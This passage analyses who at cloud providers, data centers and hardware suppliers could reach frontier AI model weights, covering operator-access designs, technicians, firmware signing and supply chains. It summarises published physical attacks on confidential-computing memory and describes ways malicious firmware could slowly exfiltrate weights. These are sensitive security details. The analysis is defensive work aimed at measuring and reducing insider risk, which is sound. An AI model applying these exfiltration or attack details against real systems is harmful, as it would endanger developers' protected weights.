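If the claims in the previous section hold, a Nitro host administrator can't look inside the Bedrock team's virtual machines, but that restriction doesn't stop the Bedrock team from logging in to its own machines. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* makes the same distinction for customers. It suggests that a customer with highly sensitive data consider keeping its own operators out too, which takes a specially configured system image on top of Nitro.

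Bedrock originally limited its own staff's access with the "least privilege" model that AWS uses generally. Each operator gets access to the fewest systems needed for a task, for only as long as the task requires, and AWS logs and audits access to systems holding customer data. Staff could therefore still get access when they needed it for a task.

In 2025, AWS launched Mantle, a new engine for running models on Bedrock, with a stricter design. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Anthony Liguori, the lead engineer, wrote that no AWS operator can sign in to the underlying machines or access customer data. Mantle lacks the usual tools for this, such as Secure Shell, the standard program for remote logins, and accepts only signed and verified software updates. The parts that handle model weights also rely on attestation.

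Liguori's explicit promise covers customers' prompts and the model's answers, not the weights. But if nobody can log in, nobody can browse the weights either, so the design should protect them too. In *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026), AWS also claims "industry-leading" protection for model weights on Mantle.

The copies of models on Bedrock may not all run on Mantle. In February, AWS (2026) described two "endpoints", the addresses to which customers send requests, and named Mantle as the engine behind only one. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists the latest GPT and Claude models among those that the Mantle endpoint supports, but copies of the same models could also run elsewhere in the service. NCC Group's Nitro review predates Mantle by more than two and a half years. AWS has since commissioned NCC Group to review zero operator access in its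 service for managing software containers, where AWS says that staff can deploy software only through a trusted pipeline. A similar review of Mantle would be more useful for counting who can reach weights.

### How Google and Microsoft control their staff

Google and Microsoft mostly describe their main controls as rules for staff who sometimes need access, whereas Amazon says that no means of access exists.

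Google Cloud's Access Transparency feature logs what Google's staff do when they access a customer's content, and their reason for doing so. The Access Approval feature lets customers require Google to ask them first. Both have exceptions. For example, Google doesn't produce an Access Transparency log when the law forbids it to notify the customer.

Google internally uses Binary Authorization for Borg (Borg is the software that assigns work to its servers). Before a program can run in production, the system checks that colleagues have reviewed it and that Google built it from approved source code. The check is meant to stop engineers from stealing data by deploying software. Google documents an emergency path that lets engineers bypass the check during an incident, with alerts and a later review. According to NCC Group, Amazon's Nitro design has no such path.

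Microsoft says that its engineers have no standing access to customer data on Azure and have to request temporary access when they need it. Customers can turn on Customer Lockbox, which requires their approval in addition to Microsoft's. Typically, an engineer working on a support ticket asks to see the customer's data, and the customer has four days to answer before the request expires. Microsoft makes exceptions for emergencies such as major outages, for legal demands, and for engineers who come across customer data while troubleshooting the platform.

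Both companies also sell virtual machines that use confidential computing, which comes closer to Amazon's claim.

Access Approval and Customer Lockbox give control to the customer whose data is involved. That works well when a developer rents virtual machines, because the developer is the customer, but it may not work for a managed model service. On Bedrock, Amazon's team runs Claude in an account that belongs to Amazon. If Google's team likewise runs Claude in a Google account, Anthropic might never see an access request, depending on its contract with Google.

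The difference also affects any count. If Amazon's design works as described, the number of operators who can log in to a Nitro host is zero, and an auditor could try to disprove that. For a system based on requests, the provider has to choose whether to count the engineers eligible for access or only those who received it.

### Four people at a cloud company

An engineer who can't log in to any server but works on the software that Amazon sends to its hosts has no authorized access. Their effective access depends on whether one person can get a harmful update through review, testing and signing. NCC Group concluded that one person could not do this for Nitro.

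Two engineers working together might be able to reach weights that neither could reach alone, and a headcount captures this poorly. Suppose 40 people can write and review host updates, and each update needs an author and a reviewer. The correct count of individuals with effective access is zero, yet any pair of the 40 might have it. Reporting "any two of 40" would be much more informative than reporting either "zero" or "40". To check that figure, an auditor would need to know how many people must approve an update, who controls the signing keys, and whether anyone can skip a step. The auditor would also have to read the hypervisor's code, which NCC Group didn't review.

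An SRE or support engineer who has to request access has neither kind of access before the request, although they may be eligible for it. After approval, they are permitted to enter a system and fix something, but usually not to read the weights stored there. If the approval gives them administrative rights on a machine with decrypted weights, they have effective access until the approval expires.

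The number of such people again depends on the period a count covers. If 200 engineers are eligible and 15 approvals a month last eight hours each, access totals 120 hours in a 720-hour month, so the average number of people with access at any moment is one-sixth. A spot check would usually find nobody, a monthly report would list up to 15 people, and a list of eligible staff would have 200 names.

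Time limits also provide less protection than they seem to. Copying a one-terabyte model in eight hours takes a steady 35 megabytes per second, which is easy for a data-center server. A cap on outgoing data would protect the weights better. Whether the eligible engineers belong in a count depends on what an approval lets them do, whether the machine limits outgoing data, and how often approvers refuse requests, since an approver who almost never refuses provides little check.

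A member of the Bedrock service team has the best claim to authorized access. The developer delivered its model to Amazon so that this team could run it, and the definition used here requires only permission to use the weights. But that permission belongs to the team as a whole, and Amazon may let few or none of the members open the files. Holden Karnofsky's impression is that Anthropic's partners have some people with authorized access, though fewer than Anthropic has, which could describe a small group within such a team.

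This person's effective access depends on the engine. Under Bedrock's older design, an operator with a legitimate task could get into systems that held customer data, and probably systems that held weights. Under Mantle, nobody can log in, and the remaining route is a malicious update to the serving software. Amazon's signing process is the main obstacle to such an update.

The best evidence would show who controls the decryption key. If the key system releases the key only to machines whose attestation matches approved software, a team member who alters the software can't get the key. The people who can change the list of approved software, or the rule for releasing the key, then control access to the weights. For a team of 300, there might be five such people, and they might not belong to the Bedrock team. Liguori's post describes attestation for the services that handle weights but doesn't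 identify who controls the key or the rule.

The executive probably has no login or tools and doesn't know how the serving software works. I'd count this person as having neither kind of access when acting alone, unless a contract grants it.

An executive could instead act through others, ordering one engineer to write the update, another to approve it and a third to sign it. A rule that requires several people to take part offers little protection if they all report to the person breaking it.

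Many people would still have to handle the order, and any of them could refuse or tell the developer. Karnofsky doubted that executives would go along with such a theft. Oliver Habryka worried that a company could quietly send a developer's new server to a different machine, and the Nitro design partly protects against this. Redford and Kuan found that the system can identify whether a component belongs in production, and that its checks prevent anyone from moving the component to another environment. But Amazon wrote those checks and could rewrite them. NCC Group gave no assurance about such departures from policy, whether Amazon chose them or was compelled to make them.

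Evidence about the executive would therefore have to come from outside the provider's control. A developer could keep the decryption key and release it only after checking a machine's attestation, though on a Nitro server the developer would still depend on Amazon's hardware to produce an accurate attestation. An outside auditor could make repeated, unannounced checks that the software running on the hosts matches the reviewed code. Neither measure would cover an executive who sent a technician to open the server instead of asking an engineer to change its software.

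## Data-center technicians who can touch the servers

A data-center technician usually has no login to a server and no permission to use the weights on it, but can touch the machine. The rules that stop a cloud company's engineers from logging in remotely don't prevent that. NCC Group excluded physical security from its review of Amazon's Nitro System. How much physical contact helps someone get the weights depends on how close they can get and whether the weights are encrypted at the time.

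### Building, rack and server

Many of the people who enter a data center never touch a server. Guards patrol the site, cleaners work in the corridors and sometimes in the server halls, and electricians and cooling engineers maintain the power and cooling equipment. The operator's own technicians install and repair the servers. Manufacturers send contractors for faults that those technicians can't fix. At a colocation site, where one company owns the building and another owns the servers, the landlord's technicians often do small jobs for tenants, such as restarting a machine or swapping a cable.

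Entering the building, reaching a particular rack and opening a particular server are separate permissions. Sites differ, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Person | Enter the building | Reach a given rack | Open a given server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's repair technician | Yes | In assigned halls | For an assigned repair |
| Colocation landlord's technician | Yes | If the tenant allows it | At the tenant's request |
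| Manufacturer's repair contractor | For a booked visit | With an escort | The faulty machine only |
| Guard | Yes | Often holds keys for emergencies | No |
| Cleaner | Yes | Sometimes the hall, but not locked racks | No |

Hyperscalers put a lot of effort into physical security. In *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, writing as an outsider, lists armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's data centers, and describes Amazon's and Microsoft's as comparable. The engineer mainly argues that attestation doesn't by itself prove who controls a machine or whether anyone has tampered with it, and that trusting a data center's physical security is the most practical approach for now.

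No hyperscaler appears to publish how many people hold each level of access, at one site or in total. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* gives the only public estimate, a guess of 2,000 to 3,000 people, which counts technicians together with everyone else who has access to systems that process weights.

The count depends heavily on the level of access, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 500 people at a site can enter the building, 120 can enter the halls where a developer's models run, 40 can unlock those racks, and 15 may open an accelerator server. If the developer's weights are at 25 such sites with separate staff, the totals are 12,500, 3,000, 1,000 and 375. If each site does six one-hour repairs a day on these servers, about six people across all 25 sites have a server open at any given moment. "People with physical access to the weights" could reasonably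 describe any of these five groups.

### What touching the hardware yields

An encrypted disk is worth the least without its key, but it still has some value. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running AI models inside protected hardware, warns about thieves who take encrypted weights and wait until they can get the key or break the encryption. A model loses much of its value during the wait as newer ones come out, but one that helps with weapons could stay dangerous for years.

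Weights in motion are harder to generalize about. Software should encrypt the traffic between storage and the server, so tapping a network cable gains an attacker no more than stealing the disk. Inside the server, the weights pass unencrypted from the main processor to the accelerators unless the accelerators support confidential computing. Large models also need many accelerators linked by fast connections, and the paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic does not cover the security of these links. During inference, the links mostly carry intermediate results rather than weights.

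The decrypted weights in an accelerator's memory are hard to reach. Manufacturers normally build this memory into the same package as the processor, so a technician can't unplug a module or insert a device into its slot. The memory also loses its data soon after the power is cut, though Pattern Labs and Anthropic list "cold boot" attacks, which recover data from memory just after a machine loses power, among the physical risks to protected hardware.

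An attacker's best target may be the system that holds the decryption key, which never runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if a developer keeps the key in the cloud company's own key service, the company has both physical and network access to the key system. A technician who services that hardware could matter more than one who replaces accelerators, and a count restricted to people who enter the accelerator halls would leave out the key-system technicians.

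### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

Confidential computing is supposed to make physical access less useful, because a person who taps a server's encrypted memory should see only scrambled data. Intel's SGX protects part of a program this way, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

In 2025, academic teams in Europe and the United States showed that an interposer, an inexpensive device fitted between a server's memory and its motherboard, could defeat these protections. In *TEE.fail*, a summary of the most recent of the attacks, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write that some earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand equipment for under $1,000.

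| Attack | Disclosed | Protection broken | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | AMD's SEV | $10 | Access to protected memory |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under €50 | On Intel, the ability to read and change protected memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
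| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program on an AMD server |

SecurityWeek reported the $10 figure for BadRAM, and KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM, reported the €50 figure. Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail works with DDR5, which the latest server processors use.

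The attacks all work because current server processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time. An observer can therefore notice when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out what it is if there are few possibilities. Chuang and colleagues call this a step back from Intel's earlier design for personal computers. Intel made the change so that it could protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, and has indicated that it can't fix the problem on existing processors with an update.

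None of these teams extracted a frontier model's weights. They mostly recovered keys, which are small and have a recognizable structure, whereas a model's weights are terabytes of varied numbers. Their results therefore don't show that anyone with $1,000 and physical access to a server could read Claude's weights from its memory.

If a developer relies on attestation to decide which machines get the decryption key for the weights, someone who steals the signing key behind an attestation can forge one and might obtain the decryption key. Chuang and colleagues did something close to this when they ran a chatbot's interface without protection but passed NVIDIA's confidential computing check by using an attestation from a different computer. A similar trick might work on a developer's key server unless it also checks which machine is requesting the key. The thief would still need a copy of the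 encrypted weights.

The attacks also require more than physical access to the server. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) includes a description of TEE.fail in which the attacker must compromise the operating system's kernel as well as install a hardware device. A technician normally controls no software on the host, and so would need help from a colleague who does, or another way to gain that control.

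### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD didn't dispute the results. Intel replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks, citing a 2021 document that set out these limits, and declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It recommended an optional integrity feature on newer processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM. In October 2025, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that the newer attack extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, and said the company's position hadn't changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

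Schneier, a well-known security writer, objected that physical access is exactly what confidential computing should guard against. His objection has force because cloud companies sell the technology partly as a way to protect customers' data from the companies themselves. According to KU Leuven, the aim is to shield data "even from the cloud provider itself".

The disagreement comes from an odd feature of the threat model, the list of attackers a design is meant to resist. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, explains that the company that owns the server usually also runs the hypervisor. A customer who relies on SEV-SNP treats an Amazon or Google engineer who runs the software as a possible attacker, but has to trust a technician from the same company who looks after the hardware.

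The usual remedy, checking that a processor is in a secure cloud site, does not protect against the technicians employed there to open its servers. Fixing the encryption needs new hardware, and Chuang and colleagues report that users of the technology have been turning to these location checks instead. Some also accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. Intel similarly advises customers to understand how well a platform is physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control. These checks work well against a stranger who buys a server and attacks it at home, which was a serious problem for the blockchain projects that Chuang and colleagues broke into.

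### What confidential inference would need

Confidential inference is the use of this protected hardware to run an AI model. For model weights, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a chain of requirements, all of which have to hold:

- The developer encrypts the weights before storing them, and only a protected environment can decrypt them.
- The protected environment proves what software it is running before a key server releases the key.
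- The developer and the provider can both inspect the software's source code and check that the installed version matches it.
- The accelerators are inside the protected boundary, with their debugging features off.
- The provider can't get at the key server.

For models that need RAND's top two security levels, the hardware must also resist physical attack. RAND wants the key never to leave the protected environment, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic infer that the developer would effectively have to run the key server in that environment too. They describe this as a hard engineering problem.

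Habryka took this paper as evidence against Anthropic. He argued that most of the measures weren't standard practice in data centers, and that Anthropic wouldn't have framed them as it did if its providers already had them in place. His inference goes a little beyond the text, which is a general design guide and doesn't survey providers. But *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic's summary of the work, largely supports him on physical security. Anthropic wrote that not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, and that ways to share encrypted memory between a server and its accelerators weren't well established. Until that changed, it would rely on its compute providers for physical security.

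Anthropic also described a system it was building in the meantime. A small, heavily reviewed program decrypts the weights in an isolated virtual machine and passes them to the accelerator, so most other software on the server can change freely without endangering the weights. This is a sensible defense against a hacked server or a careless engineer, but not against someone opening the case, since the weights would reach the accelerator unencrypted if the chip lacked confidential computing features.

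Accelerators available in 2026 provide part of what the paper calls for. NVIDIA's H100, the paper's one example of an accelerator with built-in support, can decrypt data inside the chip, turn off debugging and produce its own attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference presentation on NVIDIA's system, calls the system a major step forward but finds that it protects bulk data better than the surrounding information, such as the records that track messages between processor and GPU. Because much of the system is proprietary, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) could examine only one open-source component directly and filled some of the gaps with reasoned guesses.

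NVIDIA's scheme still has two weaknesses for a developer worried about technicians. First, SecurityWeek's report on TEE.fail explained that the scheme uses a confidential virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor, so a physical attack on an Intel or AMD processor can undermine the GPU's guarantees too. Second, NVIDIA's features cover only part of Anthropic's fleet, which also includes Amazon's and Google's chips. Google has its own protected system for AI, but *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open-source alternative, describes Google's security claims as difficult to verify because the software is closed. It also describes the 2025 white paper on Google's system as a high-level overview without an implementation that others could deploy.

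### Does standing next to a server amount to access?

The argument for answering no starts with the difficulty of the theft. A technician would need to bring in the equipment, fit it to a live machine without being detected by guards or cameras, obtain control of the host's software, and get the results out. The Ritual engineer calls this kind of attack "loud" because it takes a chain of people who know about it, any of whom might report it. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a September paper on defending against these attacks, likewise treats guarded data centers as more resistant, since the attacker must install a device on the machine. A technician in a large shared hall also may not know which customer is using which server, although a developer that fills a whole hall with its own accelerators loses that protection.

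The physical part of the attack looks like ordinary maintenance. Published accounts of TEE.fail put it at between three and fifteen minutes, well within a normal repair visit, and technicians routinely replace faulty memory modules. The KU Leuven team named data-center maintenance staff as one way for an attacker to reach a motherboard, and said that Battering RAM leaves no trace. Guards and biometric locks protect much less against technicians than against outsiders, because they let technicians in. Amazon bans operator logins, but according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Nitro doesn't help a customer who is worried about an AWS insider with physical access.

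Much of the disagreement is about whether the technician acts alone. A lone technician has contact with the server but probably not effective access, at least where the provider's software controls work as described. A technician and an engineer who controls the host's software may together have effective access that neither has alone. An executive who ordered the theft, as in Habryka's scenario, could supply the engineer and assign the repair, which would remove most of the obstacles that make the attack easy to notice.

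A provider asked how many technicians can reach the weights could therefore truthfully answer zero if it counts only people who could do so alone. It would be more useful for the provider to give the number who are allowed to open a server that holds decrypted weights or their key, and to say what else each of them would need. If the 375 technicians in the earlier example also need one of five engineers who control the host software, those five are the better group to watch. If the accelerator link is unencrypted and a technician could read it without help, all 375 are worth watching.

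### When the technician changes employer

Anthropic's relationship to these workers is changing because it is building its own data centers. On October 19, 2026, it updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, and added data-center physical security and platform security to the goal it calls "leveling up across the board". It said both areas matter more as it builds more of its own data centers and uses more bare-metal servers. In June 2025 it relied on its compute providers for physical security, but at its own sites it will have to provide much more of that itself.

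Anthropic's new goal is to achieve "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 1, 2027, so it could meet the goal and still miss some of the physical ones. The public roadmap, which is partly redacted, doesn't mention technicians or give a headcount. The same day's update also describes a prototype Anthropic built of its main workflows under extreme security. Most of the effort went into measuring how much such a setup would reduce productivity, and the company acknowledged that it hadn't focused on matching physical controls, "in favor of other work".

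Anthropic might open a data center and hire a technician who already replaces failed accelerator boards at a cloud company's site where Claude runs. The technician would do the same work, with the same contact with the servers, but would now appear in a count of Anthropic staff with access to systems that process weights. If Anthropic hired 40 such technicians and its count had been 80, the count would rise to 120, even though no more people could open a server running Claude. A count of people authorized to use the weights would stay at 80, since replacing a board doesn't require permission to read them.

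If Anthropic used a contractor instead, the same 40 technicians would be counted only if the count included contractors. Leaving contractors out would give a developer that wanted a low number a reason to outsource the work. Screening rules might still apply to the technicians even if they weren't counted.

Hiring the technician would also change whether Anthropic's security standard applies to them. On Karnofsky's reading, the standard commits Anthropic to stopping partner employees who have physical access but no authorization. Once hired, the technician would be a "sophisticated insider" under the written definition, and so would be added to the count and no longer fall under that commitment.

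Security could be better even though the count is larger, because at its own site Anthropic can choose the technicians, install the cameras and keep the access logs. Someone comparing the two counts without knowing who employed the technicians before would see only that 40 more people could get near the weights.

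## Chip, server and firmware suppliers

Firmware engineers at a chip maker may never visit a data center, but their code runs on every server that contains the chip. A server that runs a large model usually has firmware from several companies, with separate firmware for its accelerators, network cards and baseboard management controller (BMC). The BMC is a small separate computer on the main board that administrators use to monitor, restart and reinstall the server remotely, even when the main processor is off.

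The harm malicious firmware could do depends on the device. Accelerator firmware controls the memory that holds the decrypted weights. A network card mostly handles encrypted traffic, but many cards can read the server's main memory directly. Malicious firmware on such a card could copy the weights on their way to the accelerators, unless the server restricts which memory the card can reach. A baseboard management controller (BMC) usually can't read the weights, but it can change the software that the server starts with, which may be enough to expose them.

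In much of Anthropic's fleet, the cloud company is also the hardware supplier. Amazon designs the Trainium chips and the Nitro Cards, and Google designs its TPUs. An Amazon engineer who writes Nitro firmware is therefore both cloud staff and supplier staff. NVIDIA mostly supplies accelerators for servers that other companies own and run.

### How firmware reaches a server

The engineers who design a chip decide which functions to leave to firmware and whose signature the chip will accept. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for protecting AI models from attacks by the most capable states. It warns that an attacker who alters a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection.

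Programmers then write the firmware, colleagues review it, and a build system turns it into the file that the device will run. Some of the code may come from people outside the company, because firmware often includes open-source software. In 2024, for example, a malicious backdoor turned up in a common Linux tool for remote logins. According to RAND, an open-source maintainer had incorporated it unknowingly.

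Next, the manufacturer signs the file, using a private key to produce a signature from the file's contents. A linked public key can check the signature but can't produce one. Changing even one character of the file makes the signature invalid. Manufacturers normally keep the private key in a hardware security module, a device that signs files without revealing the key. An employee who is allowed to use the module can sign a bad file but can't copy the key.

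Server makers and cloud companies distribute the signed file and decide when to install it. They can delay an update, but they can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

The device checks the firmware's signature at installation against a public key that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to reject unsigned firmware even when it comes from someone with full control of the server. The device should also refuse old releases, because otherwise an attacker could reinstall a genuine version with a known flaw.

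The last step is attestation, in which the chip reports a signed fingerprint of its firmware. How much this helps depends on which firmware the developer accepts before it releases the decryption key for the weights. If the developer accepts any firmware the manufacturer has signed, a malicious signed release will pass. If it accepts only versions that someone has examined, a release secretly made for one customer should be detected. Neither policy detects a backdoor in an approved version, and Thiergart and colleagues note that an attacker who can modify the firmware can disable attestation itself.

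Signature checks therefore protect the weights well against cloud engineers and technicians, but they do so by trusting the manufacturer.

### Three kinds of vendor staff

The phrase "vendor staff" covers field engineers, remote support engineers, and the people who write and sign firmware. Their positions have little in common.

A manufacturer's field engineer who repairs equipment at the data center has about the same contact with the server as any other repair technician, but may also bring replacement parts and diagnostic software. Signature checks limit what the engineer can install. Diagnostic software running with administrative rights could still read decrypted weights from memory, although operators normally take a faulty server out of service first, which clears the weights.

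Visitors can bring malware into a site. RAND cites press reports about Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz site with a USB drive, and attacked five vendors beforehand. At the sites that Thiergart and colleagues describe, someone with the highest clearance would have to escort a visiting vendor continuously and log everything the vendor did.

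A remote support engineer works from the vendor's office and may ask for a remote session when a customer reports a fault. If the session includes administrative rights on a server that is running a model, the engineer has effective access to the weights until the session ends. The customer can watch, record and cut off the session.

The engineer may instead ask for a memory dump, a copy of a device's memory at the time of the fault. If a one-terabyte model is spread evenly across 16 accelerators, a full dump from one of them could contain about 62 gigabytes of decrypted weights. That isn't much use alone, but a vendor that received dumps from all 16 positions, even months apart, could assemble the whole model if the developer hadn't replaced it in the meantime. A dump of the server's main memory might contain the 32-byte decryption key, which would let someone who already had the encrypted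 weights decrypt them.

Dumps also last longer than sessions and may stay in the vendor's ticket system for years, where other support staff can open them. One request for help could therefore give dozens of people effective access. These people would not have authorized access in the usual sense, since the customer meant to share a fault report. In a managed model service, the cloud company would be the customer, and it might send a dump without the developer knowing. Customers can avoid much of this by removing the weights and keys from a dump before they send it.

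Attackers can also reach a company through its vendors' own vendors. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, through a third-party vendor with access to Okta's systems. RAND reports that the breach gave the group access to 366 companies.

Firmware developers and signing-key holders normally have no access to weights, but malicious firmware could give them access without a site visit or a login session. A developer would need to get a backdoor through code review, and a key holder would need someone to write the malicious code.

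| Role | Authorized access to weights | Effective access to weights |
|---|---|---|
| Field engineer | No | Usually none alone; possible if the server still holds decrypted weights |
| Remote support engineer | Rarely, though permitted to use the session or read the dump | Yes, if the session or dump exposes the weights |
| Firmware developer | No | None until a malicious release is installed |
| Signing-key holder | No | None until a malicious release is installed |

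### Stolen keys and flawed firmware

Attackers have stolen code-signing keys from Microsoft, and hundreds of malicious programs have used them, according to RAND. Some of these programs attacked Windows computers directly, and others attacked software suppliers. In principle, such a key makes malware look like trusted Windows software, but the attacker still has to get the malware onto each computer, and Microsoft can make Windows reject the key. A stolen firmware key would be harder to cancel because the matching public key is fixed in the hardware. Some chips have spare keys, but operators would have to switch every affected machine to one.

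In the Storm-0558 attack on Microsoft's Outlook email service, the attackers obtained a key that let them forge login tokens. They used the tokens to get into accounts at dozens of organizations without breaking into each one separately. The tokens worked only on services that accepted that key. A stolen attestation key could similarly expose model weights, and a thief with the manufacturer's own key could forge attestations even for machines the manufacturer never made.

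In the third case, a breach of the hardware maker Gigabyte revealed flaws in server-management firmware that, in RAND's summary, "imperiled" millions of data-center servers. The case involved no stolen signing key. The flawed firmware had a genuine signature, which proves who released a file but not that its code is safe, so attestation would have reported it as an approved version. An attacker would still have had to reach the vulnerable controllers, which data centers commonly keep on a separate network. RAND doesn't mention anyone using the flaws to take over a server. But anyone who learned of them could have tried, and most of those people wouldn't have been on a list of Gigabyte's staff.

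The usual defense against known flaws is to update quickly. RAND's third security level gives production systems seven days to install critical security updates, compared with 21 days for security updates at the second level, and the policy covers firmware. A short deadline helps with flaws like Gigabyte's but leaves less time to examine a release that a malicious employee of the supplier got signed. RAND also recommends frequently comparing the software on each machine with a protected reference copy, which wouldn't help if the bad release had already become the reference copy.

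### Getting the weights out

Malicious firmware must send the weights out before a thief can use them. Anthropic divides an attack into getting in, gaining further access, and taking the data. It puts supply-chain attacks in the first phase, and its limits on outgoing traffic apply to the last. In 2025 Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said it expected them eventually to make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems.

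A supplier whose firmware runs on many servers could evade such limits more easily, because every server running a model has access to the same weights. Firmware on 1,000 servers could send out a one-terabyte model by having each server send a different gigabyte, which takes less than 400 bytes per second over 30 days. A monitor looking for unusual traffic from individual machines would probably miss this, but a cap on total traffic leaving the site could stop it.

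RAND's fourth security level includes a hardware-enforced cap of this kind, with 5% of the model's size per year as an example. At that rate, copying the model from one site would take 20 years. But RAND allows several protected sites, each with its own copy. If each site also has its own cap, firmware at 20 sites could send out the whole model in a year. Few attackers other than a supplier could get inside 20 sites at once.

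Thiergart and colleagues also call for a physical limit on traffic leaving the isolated systems that hold the weights, intended to work even if every other defense fails. Their design has no connections to outside networks and is for developing, training and internally using models. It doesn't cover the model copies that serve the public from a cloud company's data centers, where a firmware attack would have more machines to target and more outgoing traffic to hide in.

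### Why a headcount fits badly

Suppose an accelerator maker has 300 engineers who can change its firmware, 12 others who can approve a release, and 5 more who control the signing key, any 3 of whom can together sign a release. As with a cloud company's software updates, the number of individuals with effective access is zero, although 317 people could contribute to a malicious release. An AI developer can't learn much about its risk from either number, because the risk depends more on how thorough the reviewers are, where the company keeps the key, and whether the key holders all report to the same manager.

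The same 317 people also work for every customer at once. If six AI developers each counted them, the six counts together would include 1,902 supplier staff.

A count of people who can reach the weights today would leave out all 317, since none of them has access until someone installs a malicious release. At a customer that installs critical updates within seven days, the count could change that quickly. An engineer who left three years ago would be on no current staff list, but could still know how to use a backdoor they wrote that is still in place.

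A headcount also doesn't show who controls the supplier. Customers could have vetted every engineer at Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, without learning that the CIA and German intelligence had secretly bought the company. The operation, called Rubicon, gave the agencies access to classified information from dozens of countries over several decades.

Counting signing authorities avoids several of these problems. A signing authority is whoever controls a key that a device accepts for firmware. A developer could list them for each type of server that holds its weights, as in this hypothetical example:

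| Component | Server with bought-in parts | Cloud company's own design |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Chip maker | Cloud company |
| Main processor | Processor maker | Processor maker |
| Management controller | Server maker | Cloud company |
| Network card | Network-card maker | Cloud company |
| Storage drives | Drive maker | Drive maker |

The first server has five authorities and the second has three. Two appear in both columns, so a developer that used both kinds of server would depend on six. The developer could name all six and ask each one how many people must approve a release and where it keeps the key. A count of companies could be too low, because a company that uses separate keys for different products would count more than once.

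Among the authorities in the table, the accelerator maker matters more than the drive maker, because its firmware controls the memory where the weights are decrypted, while the drive's firmware should handle only encrypted weights. The processor maker also matters, because the protections on NVIDIA's accelerators depend partly on the main processor.

### RAND's recommendations and the SL5 draft

RAND's security requirements for suppliers apply to whole companies. From its third security level up, any provider whose "employees, code, or services" could access sensitive material must be as secure as the AI developer. This includes a firmware maker whose code could access that material, even if its staff have no login. RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people apply to direct ways of working with the weights, and it sets no cap for supplier staff.

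The fourth level requires source-code audits of all hardware used on devices. RAND described network cards and GPUs as a particularly large gap. The fifth level allows hardware only from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, much more than about ordinary hacking.

RAND's July 2026 follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts this framework to the know-how behind models, so the 2024 report remains RAND's main guidance on weights. The closest successor on weights is the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026. The task force is a non-profit founded a year earlier to prepare for RAND's fifth security level. The draft's acknowledged contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who don't necessarily endorse everything in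 it. The draft adds requirements to an existing US government catalog of security controls. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so the task force may have left a missing measure for a later version.

| | RAND, 2024 | SL5 draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Source-code audits of hardware; fast updates | Accelerators accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer |
| Choice of supplier | At the top level, in-house or extremely reliable sources only | Several suppliers where feasible, with an inventory ranked by risk |
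| Suppliers' suppliers | Monitor and secure the full supply chain | Contracts pass the requirements down to subcontractors |
| Supplier staff | Covered through the supplier's own security | Screening and a sensitivity level for each outside developer |
| New hardware | Validate as secure | Test a sample of accelerators before accepting them |

The draft is more specific than RAND's report about how firmware should work, but it also relies more on the manufacturer's signature. The sample tests check that accelerators reject unsigned firmware, keep the host out of protected memory and produce valid attestations. These tests would expose a product whose protections don't work, but they would be unlikely to find a backdoor in a properly signed release or in a few altered chips among thousands. The government control that the tests are based on also covers updates, but Thiergart and colleagues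 describe a test only for new accelerators.

The screening requirement comes closest to a headcount. The underlying control has a component's maker give its customer a list of everyone authorized to work on developing the component, so that the customer can check their screening. An AI developer could count the names on such a list, but a chip maker with many customers might well refuse to provide one. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI companies to negotiate security features while a chip is still in design, because they can't gain influence over it afterwards. A staff list would probably also be easiest to obtain during design.

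### Anthropic's separate line of attack

Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks as one of six ways someone might try to steal its weights, separately from attacks on employees' devices, offices and cloud-hosted systems. Its examples are attacks on software libraries, development tools and cloud providers, and they don't include chips or firmware. Its hardware measures include buying only from a restricted list of vetted vendors. Anthropic also requires security controls of "third-party partners". These requirements refer partly to deploying models, so they probably apply to Amazon and Google as hosts, but it's unclear whether they apply to a company that only sells chips.

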